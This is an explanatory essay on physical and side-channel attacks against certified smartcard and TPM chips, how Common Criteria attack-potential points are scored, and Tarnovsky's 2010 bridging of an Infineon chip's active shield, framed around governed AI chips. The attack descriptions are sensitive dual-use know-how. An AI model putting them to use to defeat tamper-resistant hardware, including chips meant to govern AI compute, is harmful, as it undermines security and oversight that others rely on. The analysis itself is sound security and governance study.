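# The track record of laboratory attacks on certified secure chips, and what it says about governed AI chips

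## What secure chips protect and how they are attacked

A secure microcontroller is a small single-chip computer designed to protect the secrets in its memory even from someone who physically holds it. Most people carry several, because smartcards such as bank cards and the SIM cards that identify phones to a network contain them, as do the cards that unlock satellite television. Manufacturers shipped 2.94 billion chip payment cards in 2025, according to ABI Research's *Smart Card Shipments to Reach 8.46 Billion by 2030*. A secure microcontroller that sits inside a larger device and holds its keys is called a secure element. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip or function in a computer that holds keys and records what software the computer started. Makers often sell these products with a certificate under Common Criteria, an international standard that requires a licensed laboratory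 to evaluate the product and a national body to certify it. Other laboratories, some in universities and some paid by television pirates, have been breaking into the same kinds of chip since the 1990s.

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator, a processor used to train and run large AI models, with hardware that enforces or reports on rules about its location or use. Ansari (2026) stresses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that an attacker would have physical possession of the chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. People who advocate governed chips therefore look to the record of smartcards, whose makers have dealt with attackers who physically possess the device for decades.

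### What the chips hold, and for whom

A SIM holds the key a phone uses to prove to the network which subscriber is calling. A bank card holds an account number, cryptographic keys and a counter of wrong PIN guesses. A pay-TV card computes the keys that decipher the channels its subscriber has paid for. In each case a company has an interest in protecting the secret, but a customer carries the chip. How much this matters depends on what the customer could gain by extracting the secret. Ross Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020), in the third edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*, notes that hacking his own SIM would only let him charge calls to his own account. A subscriber who extracts the secrets of a pay-TV card, however, can sell copies. Printer makers face a similar problem to pay-TV companies, because the chip in an ink cartridge is there to keep out cheaper cartridges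 that the printer's owner would like to be able to use.

A phone's secure element mostly protects the phone's owner. It holds contactless payment credentials and has to keep thieves from getting them.

The TPM has a wider job. *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, a page by Microsoft, which helped design it, describes how a computer with a TPM "measures" and logs each piece of software as it boots. The TPM can then certify the log to another machine, which checks that the computer is running known and up-to-date software. Engineers call this attestation. The TPM can also "seal" a disk-encryption key so that only authorised software obtains it. Microsoft objects to the phrase "smart-card on the motherboard" because of this tie to the boot process. Anderson, describing the hardware, calls the TPM chips on motherboards basically smartcard chips with an added parallel port, which is more useful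 for judging whether a TPM will withstand laboratory attacks. He also warns that in some disk-encryption schemes the TPM only limits the number of password guesses, then copies the master key into the computer's main memory, where an attacker can look for it without touching the TPM.

An ordinary microcontroller, of the kind found in household appliances, also puts a processor, memory and connections on one chip, and it usually has a lock against reading out the program. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) reported in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* that on several such devices an attacker could erase the lock and leave the rest of the memory intact. Every chip also needs extra circuitry for testing after production, which gives access to nearly everything inside. This circuitry still works on an ordinary microcontroller, whereas smartcard makers commonly blow a fuse to disconnect it. However,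 Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999) reported in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* that attackers had reconnected the fuse and used the test circuitry to copy out the whole memory.

### The parts of a secure chip

A typical smartcard chip is at most 25 square millimetres, because a larger one would be more likely to crack when the card bends. Its processor core is a simple 8-bit design in cheap cards and a 32-bit design in many more expensive ones. One memory holds the program. A second, which keeps its contents without power, holds the customer's data, keys and counters, and a small working memory holds intermediate results during a computation. A classic contact card connects to the outside only through lines for power, reset, a clock signal and data. An attacker who holds the card can therefore control its power and clock, which the owner of a larger, battery-backed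 security module can prevent.

Attackers with probes usually target the data bus, the set of wires that carries information between memory and processor. Everything in memory eventually passes along the bus, and it is much easier to tap than thousands of separate memory cells. According to Anderson, a recording of a single bus wire during encryption can be enough to reconstruct the key, unless the designers have masked the computation.

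Designers responded by encrypting data in memory and on the bus. Circuitry next to the processor decrypts the data as it arrives, so an attacker who taps the bus or reads the memory cells gets ciphertext. The processor still has to work on decrypted data, and the key has to be somewhere on the chip, so memory encryption leaves attackers a smaller target deeper inside the chip.

Sensors watch for conditions that suggest an attack, such as a clock that runs too slowly, a supply voltage out of range, or light where there should be none. False alarms can lead people to disable them. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcard processors with a detector for low clock frequency, meant to stop attackers from stepping through a program one instruction at a time. Clock signals fluctuate when a card reader powers up a card, so the detector produced many false alarms, and the card's operating system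 stopped using it. Application programmers could still turn it on, but few did.

The active shield is a mesh of monitored wires in the top metal layer, above the sensitive circuits. If someone cuts or shorts a wire, the chip should disable itself or erase its keys. The chipmaker STM introduced the idea in 1995. A smartcard has no battery, so its shield detects nothing while the card is unpowered. Kömmerling and Kuhn concluded that an attacker can disable the erasing mechanism in that state before switching the card on, and they saw no really effective short-term protection for cards against careful work of this kind. Security modules with batteries avoid this problem because their alarms always have power.

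### Invasive, semi-invasive and non-invasive attacks

Researchers sort physical attacks by how far they go into the package. An invasive attack opens the package and contacts or alters the circuit. In probing, for example, the attacker exposes the chip, makes a tiny hole in the passivation layer (the thin glassy coat over the wiring) and lowers a fine needle onto a bus wire to record the data passing through it. If the wires are too deep or too close together for a needle, attackers use a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that images, cuts and adds wiring at very small scale. Invasive attacks destroy the packaging and, according to Kömmerling and Kuhn, take hours to weeks in a specialised laboratory.

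A non-invasive attack leaves the chip's package closed. In an early example, callers put sticky tape over the contact that supplied some payphone cards with the voltage for writing to memory, which stopped the cards from deducting units. Some modern attacks use a side channel, which is any timing, power use or radiation that reveals what a chip is computing. When the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to extract keys from power measurements in 1998, every smartcard on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable. Other attacks use fault injection, which briefly disturbs the chip to cause an error the attacker can exploit, such as skipping the instruction that rejects a wrong password.

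Invasive attacks, which probe the chip with needles, cost far more and take far more skill than non-invasive attacks, which leave the package closed. Skorobogatov (2001), in *Semi-Invasive Attacks*, named the class in between. A semi-invasive attack exposes the chip but leaves the passivation layer intact and does not touch the wiring. The equipment is far cheaper than for invasive attacks, but harder to use than a non-invasive setup because the attacker has to open the package. In 2002, Skorobogatov and Anderson demonstrated a semi-invasive attack with a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope. Light makes transistors conduct, so a well-aimed flash can change what a chip computes.

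These categories leave out software attacks, which use the chip's normal connections to exploit errors in its programs or protocols. Such attacks matter even for the strongest hardware. Anderson and his students worked on the IBM 4758, a battery-backed security module for banks, from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its physical defences. But he and Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the module's banking application leak PINs and keys by sending it a series of permitted commands.

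### From one opened chip to all the others

Non-invasive attacks are cheap to carry out but hard to design, because the designer has to know the processor and its program in detail, including exactly when a particular check takes place. Invasive attacks need little knowledge at the start, and much the same tools work on a wide range of products. So attackers often begin by opening a few samples and reading out the program. The permanent program memory usually contains no keys, but it does contain the routines for communication, access control and encryption, which attackers can search for a weakness they can exploit without opening the chip. Kömmerling and Kuhn had seen pay-TV pirates do this many times. Once a non-invasive attack is ready for one type of processor and one version of its software, an attacker can usually repeat it on another card within seconds, with equipment that looks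 like an ordinary card reader.

The expensive part, reverse engineering, therefore happens only once. Anderson roughly estimates that it costs 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a card with about 100,000 gates. After that, each further clone costs only as much as reading one card's memory. Certification schemes likewise score identification (working out an attack for the first time) separately from exploitation (repeating it on another chip of the same type).

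A class break is an attack on one device that yields enough to defeat every device of its type. Anderson's examples include remote car keys, where reverse engineering led to a notable rise in car theft, and the Mifare contactless card, whose failure compromised both building locks and transport tickets. The worst case is when all the devices share a secret, as pay-TV cards often did, because a pirate who extracts it once can manufacture working cards in quantity. If every device has its own key, the attacker must still attack each one, and the damage depends on the method. Reading a key through the chip's contacts in seconds may be nearly as damaging as extracting a shared key, but a method that destroys the chip is of little use against the next one. Each iPhone, for example, has a different encryption key burned into it, and stripping down the chip to read that key ruins the phone.

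### Tamper resistance and tamper evidence

Tamper resistance means the chip prevents an attack, or at least makes it hard, while tamper evidence means the attack leaves traces an inspector can find. Kömmerling and Kuhn used bank cards and pay-TV cards to show when each is enough.

The holder of a bank card already has all the access that its keys provide, and the bank can revoke those keys, so the bank mainly needs to find out when a theft has happened. A thief who takes a card apart cannot return it to its owner unnoticed, which makes invasive attacks a modest worry for banks. A rigged reader that recovers the key without leaving a mark is a more serious threat. With pay-TV, the subscriber is the one who takes the card apart and will not report the damage. A few broken cards can compromise the whole system, and the broadcaster will not see signs of tampering on cards in a pirate's workshop,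 so it must rely entirely on the card's resistance to attack.

Many people were willing to attack pay-TV smartcards. Broadcasters usually held film rights for only one or two countries, but their signals covered most of Europe, so viewers elsewhere could not buy a card legally. Anderson recalls that the encryption of *Star Trek* in 1993 prompted many young German computer science and engineering students to look for vulnerabilities. From about 1994, attackers reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used in European pay-TV.

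This contrast is slightly overstated, because a pay-TV operator that had planned for a class break could recover from it. Broadcasters loaded spare keys and algorithms into their cards and switched to them over the air whenever pirate cards appeared, which cut off the pirates' customers until somebody repeated the attack. They could also send out new cards. Class breaks were still expensive and recurrent, and Anderson credits much of the eventual improvement to legal action against pirates.

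### Three classes of attacker

In 1991 IBM engineers proposed a classification of attackers that the field still uses. Class 1, "clever outsiders", are intelligent but may know too little about the system. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit an existing weakness. Class 2, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialised training and experience, possible access to most of the system, and often very good instruments. Class 3, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists with the most advanced tools and may recruit from class 2. Anderson considers the typical microcontroller a defence against class 1 and the IBM 4758 a defence against class 3.

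The scheme is only accurate if attackers with more skill also have more money and better equipment, which is no longer the case. Anderson remarks that class 1 attackers now rent class 3 equipment. This had begun by 1996, when Anderson and Kuhn wrote that a FIB workstation cost several million dollars but that attackers on a low budget could rent time on one. By 2020 renting one cost about a hundred dollars an hour. Class 3 now also includes commercial competitors and university groups. According to Anderson, skilled reverse engineers are the scarce resource for reconstructing a complex chip. This is a reason to count expertise and equipment separately, as the certification schemes' points systems do.

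For Anderson and Kuhn, the critical first question was whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Fairly simple protection is enough for a security module that a bank keeps in a watched computer room, but a smartcard issuer cannot watch its cards this way. The only packages they knew of that were meant to withstand a class 3 opponent with unsupervised access came from nuclear arms control. One was a seismic sensor for verifying a test ban, sealed in a steel tube at the bottom of a hole filled with concrete. The package was so solid that the seismometers would probably register any tampering, and inspectors also made random visits. Anderson and Kuhn were more pessimistic about chips. A senior official at a military agency, after reading a draft of their paper, confirmed that a designer cannot keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent and can at most "impose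 cost and delay".

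## How a certificate scores the effort of an attack

To evaluate a secure chip for a Common Criteria certificate, a laboratory attacks it, works out how much time, skill and equipment a real attacker would need for the laboratory's best attack, and converts that effort into points. The chip passes if no attack the laboratory considers feasible scores below a fixed threshold.

The EU now has one set of rules for this calculation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created a common certification scheme, the EUCC, under which makers cannot certify their own products. According to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, the older national schemes could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026.

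### Reading a certificate

A good example is the 31-page report in which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), certified a smartcard chip made by Infineon. TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory in Essen, finished evaluating the chip on 18 December 2025. BSI issued the certificate on 17 February 2026, and it expires on 16 February 2031, after the normal maximum of five years.

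The report gives two levels. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7 and describes how thoroughly the developer documented the design and the laboratory checked it. The vulnerability analysis level (AVA_VAN) runs from 1 to 5 and describes how capable an attacker the laboratory had to imitate. The Infineon chip has EAL 6 and AVA_VAN.5. AVA_VAN is the relevant level for judging whether a chip will withstand a laboratory attack. The EUCC groups the AVA_VAN levels under two labels, "substantial" for levels 1 and 2 and "high" for levels 3 to 5.

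In another report, BSI (2026) certified two Infineon TPM models at EAL 4 with AVA_VAN.4, one level below the smartcard chip. The draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* (iTeh Standards, 2026) matches AVA_VAN.4 to attackers with "moderate" attack potential and AVA_VAN.5 to those with "high" potential.

A certificate covers a precise list of items, which for the smartcard chip includes the hardware versions, the firmware version, an optional cryptographic library and seven guidance documents. The chip's variants differ only in which modules Infineon has blocked, so the laboratory tested a chip with nothing blocked. Anything the maker sells under the certificate must be identical to the certified product.

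The exclusions are harder to find. BSI did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. The evaluation also excluded delivery of the chip from Infineon to the card manufacturer and the software that the manufacturer will add, although some of the chip's protections only work if that software configures them properly. Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, shows how the industry deals with this by certifying in layers: first the chip, then a cryptographic library, then an operating system, then the finished card with its applications. Different laboratories may evaluate different layers. A product that contains a certified chip may therefore have no certificate of its own, and its maker may have ignored the chip's guidance.

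BSI lists as confidential some of the documents a sceptical reader would most like to see: the laboratory's full evaluation report, the complete security target (the document that defines what the maker claims) and the catalogue of attack methods that guided the testing. The public gets a shortened security target and the verdict.

### Why the scheme scores an attack twice

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the scoring rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made this version, the second, applicable to certifications started from 29 December 2025. Little in the method is new, because ENISA based the text on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which European certification bodies were already using.

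Evaluators score the effort of every attack once for identification and once for exploitation, then add the two scores. Identification is supposed to end with a script that describes the attack step by step. Exploitation is following that script on another chip, and evaluators assume a different attacker does this.

The general Common Criteria method does not separate the effort of demonstrating an attack from the effort of using it after, for example, somebody has published a script on the internet. ENISA explains that people who rely on smartcard certificates need to tell the two apart. This reasoning fits the history of pay-TV piracy. ENISA concedes that full sharing of an attack is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep a profitable one to themselves.

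The split is of limited use to the public because the two scores go into the confidential evaluation report, and the certificate gives only the level that their sum supports.

### The points

| Factor | Rating | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
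| | Over four months (special cases) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple expert (different fields) | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ | 9 | * |
| Access to samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
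| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard (up to €10,000) | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke (over €200,000) | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not required | 0 | n/a |
| | Restricted | 2 | n/a |
| | Sensitive | 5 | n/a |
| | Critical | 9 | n/a |

An asterisk means the attack is of no practical use to an attacker, and one is enough to give the chip a "high" rating. Every factor except equipment and expertise has a "not practical" rating, which counts as an asterisk, though for open samples that rating applies only to chips with known secrets.

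*Time* counts for more in exploitation. Taking over a month to develop an attack adds 5 points, while taking over a month to repeat it on each new chip adds 8.

*Expertise* depends on whether the attacker has to innovate. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones to a new target. Using a machine that is very difficult to operate, such as a FIB, can also count as expert work even when the attack is well known. "Multiple expert" applies only if the attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

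*Knowledge* measures how well the developer guards the information an attacker needs. The developer shares restricted information with customers under a non-disclosure agreement, but limits critical information to internal teams that strictly need it and critical+ information to a few individuals. Exploitation rarely adds points here, because the script should already contain what the second attacker needs to know.

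*Samples* are the chips an attacker uses up or needs to compare. The table stops at "over 100", but an attack that needs more chips than a set ceiling counts as not practical. For identification, the ceiling is the lower of 2,000 chips and n/(1+(log n)²), where n is the number of chips the maker expects to produce. For exploitation, it is the lower of 500 chips and n/(1+(log n)³). With a production run of 20,000, the ceilings are 1,025 and 248. If the maker claims the chip's package as part of its security, a package that is hard to remove can add up to 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation.

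*Equipment* ratings are based on the purchase price, new or refurbished. Low-end oscilloscopes and voltage-glitching equipment are standard. Probing stations, high-end lasers and low-end focused ion beam (FIB) machines are specialised, and high-end FIBs are bespoke. ENISA warns that the price thresholds do not measure the cost of an attack. An attacker who rents a FIB by the hour spends far less than €200,000. Evaluators may reconsider a bespoke rating if the machine can be rented, but they are not required to lower it.

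*Open samples* are versions of the chip that the developer lends to the laboratory. On some, evaluators can run any test program or switch off certain protections. On others, they know the secret key in advance, so they can check quickly whether an attack is working. A real attacker would have to steal such a chip or persuade an insider to supply it, and the points reflect how closely the developer controls these samples. Evaluators calculate the total with and without the open sample and normally take the lower figure. They make an exception if the attack would be impractical without a sample that the developer keeps under control, and the developer formally asserts that chips in the field lack the function the attack used. The attack then counts as not practical.

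The sum of both phases places the chip in a band:

| Attack potential the chip resists | Total points |
|---|---|
| None (no rating) | 15 or fewer |
| Basic | 16 to 20 |
| Enhanced-basic | 21 to 24 |
| Moderate | 25 to 30 |
| High | 31 or more |

A chip's result depends on the lowest-scoring attack, so it cannot pass at AVA_VAN.5 if the laboratory finds even one practical attack that scores 30 points or less.

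### A key taken by power analysis

Scores for actual products are almost never public, but *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) works through an illustrative case. Thiebeauld headed eShard, a security testing company. An attacker extracts a complete key for AES, the most widely used encryption standard, from a secure element. The attacker uses a statistical side-channel attack, which involves recording the chip's power use over many encryptions and finding the key that best explains the measurements.

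| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one month: 3 | Under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26, and the current table gives the same values. This puts the secure element in the "moderate" band, 5 points short of the 31 required for AVA_VAN.5.

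The largest entry is the 6 points for critical knowledge, which reflect the security of the developer's offices and computers more than the chip itself. If the same documents leaked onto the internet, the total would fall to 20 and the chip would drop two bands to "basic", even though the chip itself was unchanged. A designer could raise the score by adding countermeasures that slow the attack. If developing the attack took over a month and each repetition took between a week and a month, the total would rise to 31.

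A long development time does not by itself raise an attack's score enough for the chip to pass. At the low end of a sample calculation by Slegers, an expert with specialised equipment and public information needs more than six months to develop an attack, which another expert can then repeat in under a day. The attack scores 13 for identification and 11 for exploitation, a total of 24. The current table can add one point for the extra months, but a chip vulnerable to an attack scoring 25 would still fail at AVA_VAN.5.

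The scoring is stricter for chips that share a key, which leaves the design open to a class break. If the attacker recovers a master key common to all chips of the type during identification, the script contains the key and evaluators award no points for exploitation. All 31 points must then come from identification. More than four months of work by experts in several fields, using critical information and bespoke equipment on a handful of chips, scores only 24.

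### The time limit on testing

A laboratory has much less time than many attackers. ENISA budgets about three person-months for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, after the laboratory finishes its paper analysis, and one to three person-months for a product built on an already certified chip. A laboratory can deviate from these figures if it explains why to the certification body. ENISA says evaluators are unlikely in practice to spend more than three months attacking a product.

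Evaluators estimate much of the effort an attack would take. If they recover a few bytes of a key, they can work out how long the rest would take and score the complete attack. They often estimate the exploitation phase as well, without carrying it out in full. The scoring table's row for attacks of over four months exists for such extrapolation, and evaluators may use it only if their measurements, rather than a lucky result or intuition, show how the time grows. If a developer challenges a well-founded estimate, the laboratory has to do extra tests.

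Evaluators rate an attack as not practical if it takes too long to be useful. ENISA prefers to set this limit case by case. If a card holds only its own keys, and the issuer deactivates them within days of a reported loss, even a one-week attack is not practical. But an attack on a card that holds keys used across the whole system may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time after which issuers replace a generation of cards and may change the system-wide keys.

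The laboratory justifies its estimated ratings in the evaluation report, the developer can dispute them, and the certification body decides if the two cannot agree. The developer is well placed to argue about, for example, how closely it guards a document, and a point or two can decide whether a chip passes.

### What a pass asserts

BSI states that penetration tests of the Infineon chip confirmed its resistance to attackers with high attack potential in the intended environment. This means the laboratory searched for a few months, using the developer's documents and the current catalogue of attack methods, and found no practical attack that scored below 31 points. The examination was demanding because the evaluators had design information that most outsiders would struggle to get, and they tried both physical tampering and attacks that leave the chip intact.

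A pass does not rule out an easier attack. BSI confirms the result only for the day it issues the certificate, because attack methods improve. It recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, to anyone whose risk management depends on up-to-date results. BSI also states that it neither guarantees nor endorses the chip. Laboratories have later found flaws in certified products.

An attack's score falls over time. When a technique is new, the score includes the time and expertise that went into inventing it. Once the certification bodies agree that the technique is mature, evaluators stop counting that effort, so the same attack on the same chip scores lower. Equipment prices also fall, which can move a machine into a lower-scoring category. An older chip's certificate still shows the original level unless somebody asks for a review.

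A chip can also pass when an attack on it would be easy to repeat. In an extreme case that the table allows, experts from several fields spend over four months on an attack, using critical+ information and more than one kind of bespoke machine, and the attack scores 29 points for identification. Their script then lets a layman with a cheap card reader open any other chip within an hour, which adds 2 points for exploitation. The chip passes at the highest level with a total of 31. To judge how well a chip would resist attack when deployed in large numbers, a reader needs the exploitation score on its own, and would have to ask the maker for it.

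### The objection that the method only suits smartcards

GlobalPlatform is an industry association that sets standards for secure elements and for trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside a larger processor. Its group of attack experts uses ENISA's method. The group's chair, O'Donoghue (2026), argues in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that the method is very focused on smartcards and that people apply it where it wasn't meant to be used because there are few established alternatives.

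Smartcards run simple software and often hold shared keys, so the method concentrates on physical attacks. A large connected processor usually has a unique key, runs complicated software and receives regular updates. O'Donoghue considers remote attacks a much greater concern for such devices, and the points for samples and packaging mean little when the attacker never touches the chip. He also complains that the method hardly considers multi-part attacks. He cites an exploit of a protected environment on Qualcomm processors that combined four vulnerabilities, each of which would earn only 6 to 8 points for identification.

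The scoring supports his claim for software attacks. Suppose an expert spends two months finding a flaw with an ordinary computer and publishes a program that anyone can run in minutes. The attack scores 11 for identification and 2 for exploitation, and the total of 13 is below even the "basic" band. Combining several such flaws adds little to the score, because evaluators score the whole attack path once, using the highest level of expertise and equipment it needs. Difficult and easy software exploits therefore get nearly the same score. O'Donoghue's group is working on separate levels for software attacks and lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an attacker would need.

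His point about keys is weaker, because ENISA's rules already cover it. He is right that losing a unique key breaks only one device unless the attack is easy to repeat, but the rules already give no exploitation points for a stolen master key and treat revocable individual keys more leniently.

The method is meant for smartcards, secure elements and TPMs, and none of this counts against using it for them. Evaluators' experience is also concentrated in these products. By Slegers's count, smartcards made up 52 per cent of all Common Criteria certificates from 1999 to 2017 but 98 per cent of those at AVA_VAN.5. The EUCC reserves AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 for types of product with an agreed testing method, apart from exceptional cases that a national authority must approve. Thiebeauld recognised the difficulty with larger devices in 2015. A laboratory can examine all of a secure chip in depth because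 the chip is confined and closed, but he thought full coverage was impossible on a phone, which has many interfaces and suppliers.

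## The 2010 break of an Infineon Trusted Platform Module

On 2 February 2010, at the Black Hat DC conference near Washington, Christopher Tarnovsky explained how he had got inside an Infineon security chip and read its data. The chip came from the SLE 66 PE family of secure microcontrollers, which Infineon also used for its TPMs. *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) called Infineon the top maker of TPMs and cited an estimate that as many as 100 million computers contained one. Germany's BSI had issued new certificates for the chip family and for Infineon's TPM less than eleven weeks before the talk.

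Tarnovsky ran Flylogic Engineering, a Californian company that analyses the security of chips. The slides for his talk *Security Failures In Secure Devices* (2008) list ten years with the pay-TV technology company NDS, partly as a reverse engineer. He gave separate figures for working out the attack on the Infineon chip and for repeating it. These correspond to identification and exploitation in the certification schemes.

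### From loose chips to a tapped bus

Redmondmag's *Black Hat* has the fullest account of the attack. Tarnovsky began by buying chips in bulk, for pennies apiece, to experiment on and break. A wrong cut permanently disables this kind of chip, which strongly deters an attacker who has only one. With spares, Tarnovsky lost a few cents and some time on each mistake. Robertson adds that Tarnovsky dissolved the chips' hard packages in acid, using off-the-shelf chemicals.

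Tarnovsky stripped chips layer by layer, photographed each layer with optical and electron microscopes, and stacked the pictures in Photoshop. The chips' dense design made this difficult. His slides for the talk, *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor* (2010), describe chips of the time as having four or more layers of metal wiring and features smaller than 220 nanometres, roughly a three-hundredth of the width of a hair. Density slows an attacker down but cannot keep the layout secret, because a destroyed chip has the same layout as a working one. Tarnovsky could use the stacked pictures to plan a route through an intact chip.

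On a live chip, Tarnovsky first had to deal with the active shield. Cutting one of the wires in its mesh would have disabled the chip, so he traced the mesh's circuits in his pictures and worked out where to add connections so that each circuit would stay complete when he cut the stretch between them. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, calls this plan a "bridge map". Tarnovsky claimed he could open further chips in hours, which implies that the mesh followed the same path on each chip and one map was enough.

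He used a FIB to build the bridges and then open holes 3 microns wide through the mesh. The shield reacted to broken circuits, but the bridges kept the circuits whole, so the holes did not trigger it.

Robertson describes Tarnovsky taking off the mesh with rust remover, while Wilson writes that he reached the bus without disturbing the mesh. Both are probably right, but about different chips, since he could remove the mesh from a practice chip but had to leave it working on a chip he wanted to watch as it ran. Redmondmag also mentions light sensors but doesn't explain how he avoided setting them off.

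Below the shield, the chip encrypted the data in its memories. Tarnovsky therefore targeted the processor core, where instructions have to run unencrypted, and placed a very fine needle on the data bus there. BSI's (2009) certification report on Infineon's TPM lists the encryption and decryption unit as part of the processor block, which fits his description.

The instructions he recorded were from an instruction set that many engineers know well. Tarnovsky's slides list Infineon among the makers whose chips commonly use the instruction set of the 8051, a microcontroller that Intel introduced in 1980, although BSI (2009), a separate report on the SLE 66 smartcard chips, calls their processor non-standard.

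The last defence was in the software. A tap on the bus picks up only what the processor is handling, so an attacker who wants the whole memory has to make the processor fetch it. Tarnovsky told Robertson that avoiding the traps in the chip's program was a "huge problem", and he compared the chip to a ticking time bomb. His slides describe a general method of studying the recorded instructions and then using fault injection to make the processor send out data it should keep. The traps were instructions that crossed the bus unencrypted, so he could presumably study them before he risked triggering them. Avoiding them still took real work; the abstract of the talk, Black Hat's *Hacking the Smartcard Chip* (2010), describes its content as 60 per cent hardware and 40 per cent software.

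### Months to learn, hours to repeat

Redmondmag and Robertson report that Tarnovsky needed six months. Wilson, who covered the same talk, reports about nine. The abstract gives no figure more precise than "several months". None of these sources specifies whether he worked on the chip full time, so the figures are calendar months and could represent very different amounts of labour. The difference between six and nine months has little effect on a certification score, because both exceed four months, the longest period in the current scoring table.

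Sources also disagree about what the $200,000 covers. Redmondmag reported that the reverse engineering would cost about that much as a commercial job, while Robert Charette wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Tarnovsky needed about $200,000 in laboratory equipment alone. Redmondmag is more likely to be right, because its reporter, William Jackson, covered the conference, whereas Charette was commenting on press reports. Tarnovsky also quoted Wilson a price of $350 an hour for electron microscope time, which suggests that he rented at least some of the most expensive equipment.

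| Figure | Reported by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Redmondmag, Robertson | Working out the attack |
| About nine months | Wilson | Working out the attack |
| $200,000 | Redmondmag | Reverse engineering as a commercial job |
| $200,000 | IEEE Spectrum | Laboratory equipment alone |
| $350 an hour | Wilson | Microscope time, for learning or repeating |
| Six or seven hours | Redmondmag | Reaching the core and data of another chip |

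A price of $200,000 for such a job is plausible. If the project used 200 hours of microscope time, the rental would be $70,000, leaving $130,000 for several months of a specialist's work. The specialist would already have years of practice on similar chips, and the six months and $200,000 don't include the time and money spent acquiring that skill.

Tarnovsky spent most of the time learning how to attack the chip. He told Wilson that the makers' defences were not the main reason the project took so long, and that "once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard". He also used up many chips and needles while working this out. Someone who had his maps and notes would avoid most of that work and expense.

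Tarnovsky estimated that repeating the attack took six or seven hours per chip, though Redmondmag does not report how many chips he had opened at that speed. Even if he used a rented microscope for all of that time, the rental would cost between $2,100 and $2,450. An attacker would also need the chip and someone who could operate the microscope and place the needles.

It also doesn't give a success rate, which matters a great deal for a TPM. Tarnovsky could ruin practice chips freely because they were interchangeable, but the TPM in a stolen laptop holds the only copy of its keys. If half of all attempts destroyed the chip, a counterfeiter would still succeed often enough, but a spy who wanted the contents of one particular laptop would lose them half the time.

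### The certificates behind the chip

Reporters differed on the chip's exact name. Redmondmag called it the SLE 66PE and Wilson the SLE 66 CL PE. LinuxSecurity's *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM chip*, which reproduces part of a report by the news site The H, was the most specific, naming the SLE 66CLX360PE family.

BSI first certified that model on 29 January 2007, according to sec-certs' *Infineon Smart Card IC (Security Controller) SLE66CLX800PE / m1581-e12*, an entry in a database of Common Criteria certificates. It certified revised versions in 2008 and on 19 November 2009. The 2007 and 2009 certificates both give EAL 5 with AVA_VLA.4, which was the highest level of vulnerability testing in the version of Common Criteria that BSI applied to these chips, and the predecessor of AVA_VAN.5.

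The TPM had a weaker certificate than the SLE 66 chip family. On 20 November 2009, one day after renewing the family's certificate, BSI certified Infineon's SLB 9635 TPM at EAL 4 with AVA_VAN.4, which requires resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential. Infineon's current TPMs also hold AVA_VAN.4. The 2009 TPM report does not mention the SLE 66 family, so the claim that the two are linked comes from the press and Tarnovsky. However, the two certification reports list some of the same components, including a cryptographic accelerator called ACE and factory test software called STS, which is consistent with a shared design.

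| Product | Certificate date | Level of vulnerability testing | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLE66CLX360PE and related chips | 19 November 2009 | AVA_VLA.4 | High attack potential |
| SLB 9635 TPM | 20 November 2009 | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate attack potential |

On the current scale, an attack worth 25 to 30 points would contradict the smartcard chip's certificate but not the TPM's, and an attack worth 31 or more would contradict neither. A claim that the break was the failure of a top-level certificate can therefore refer only to the smartcard chip's, and it needs evidence that the attack scores below 31.

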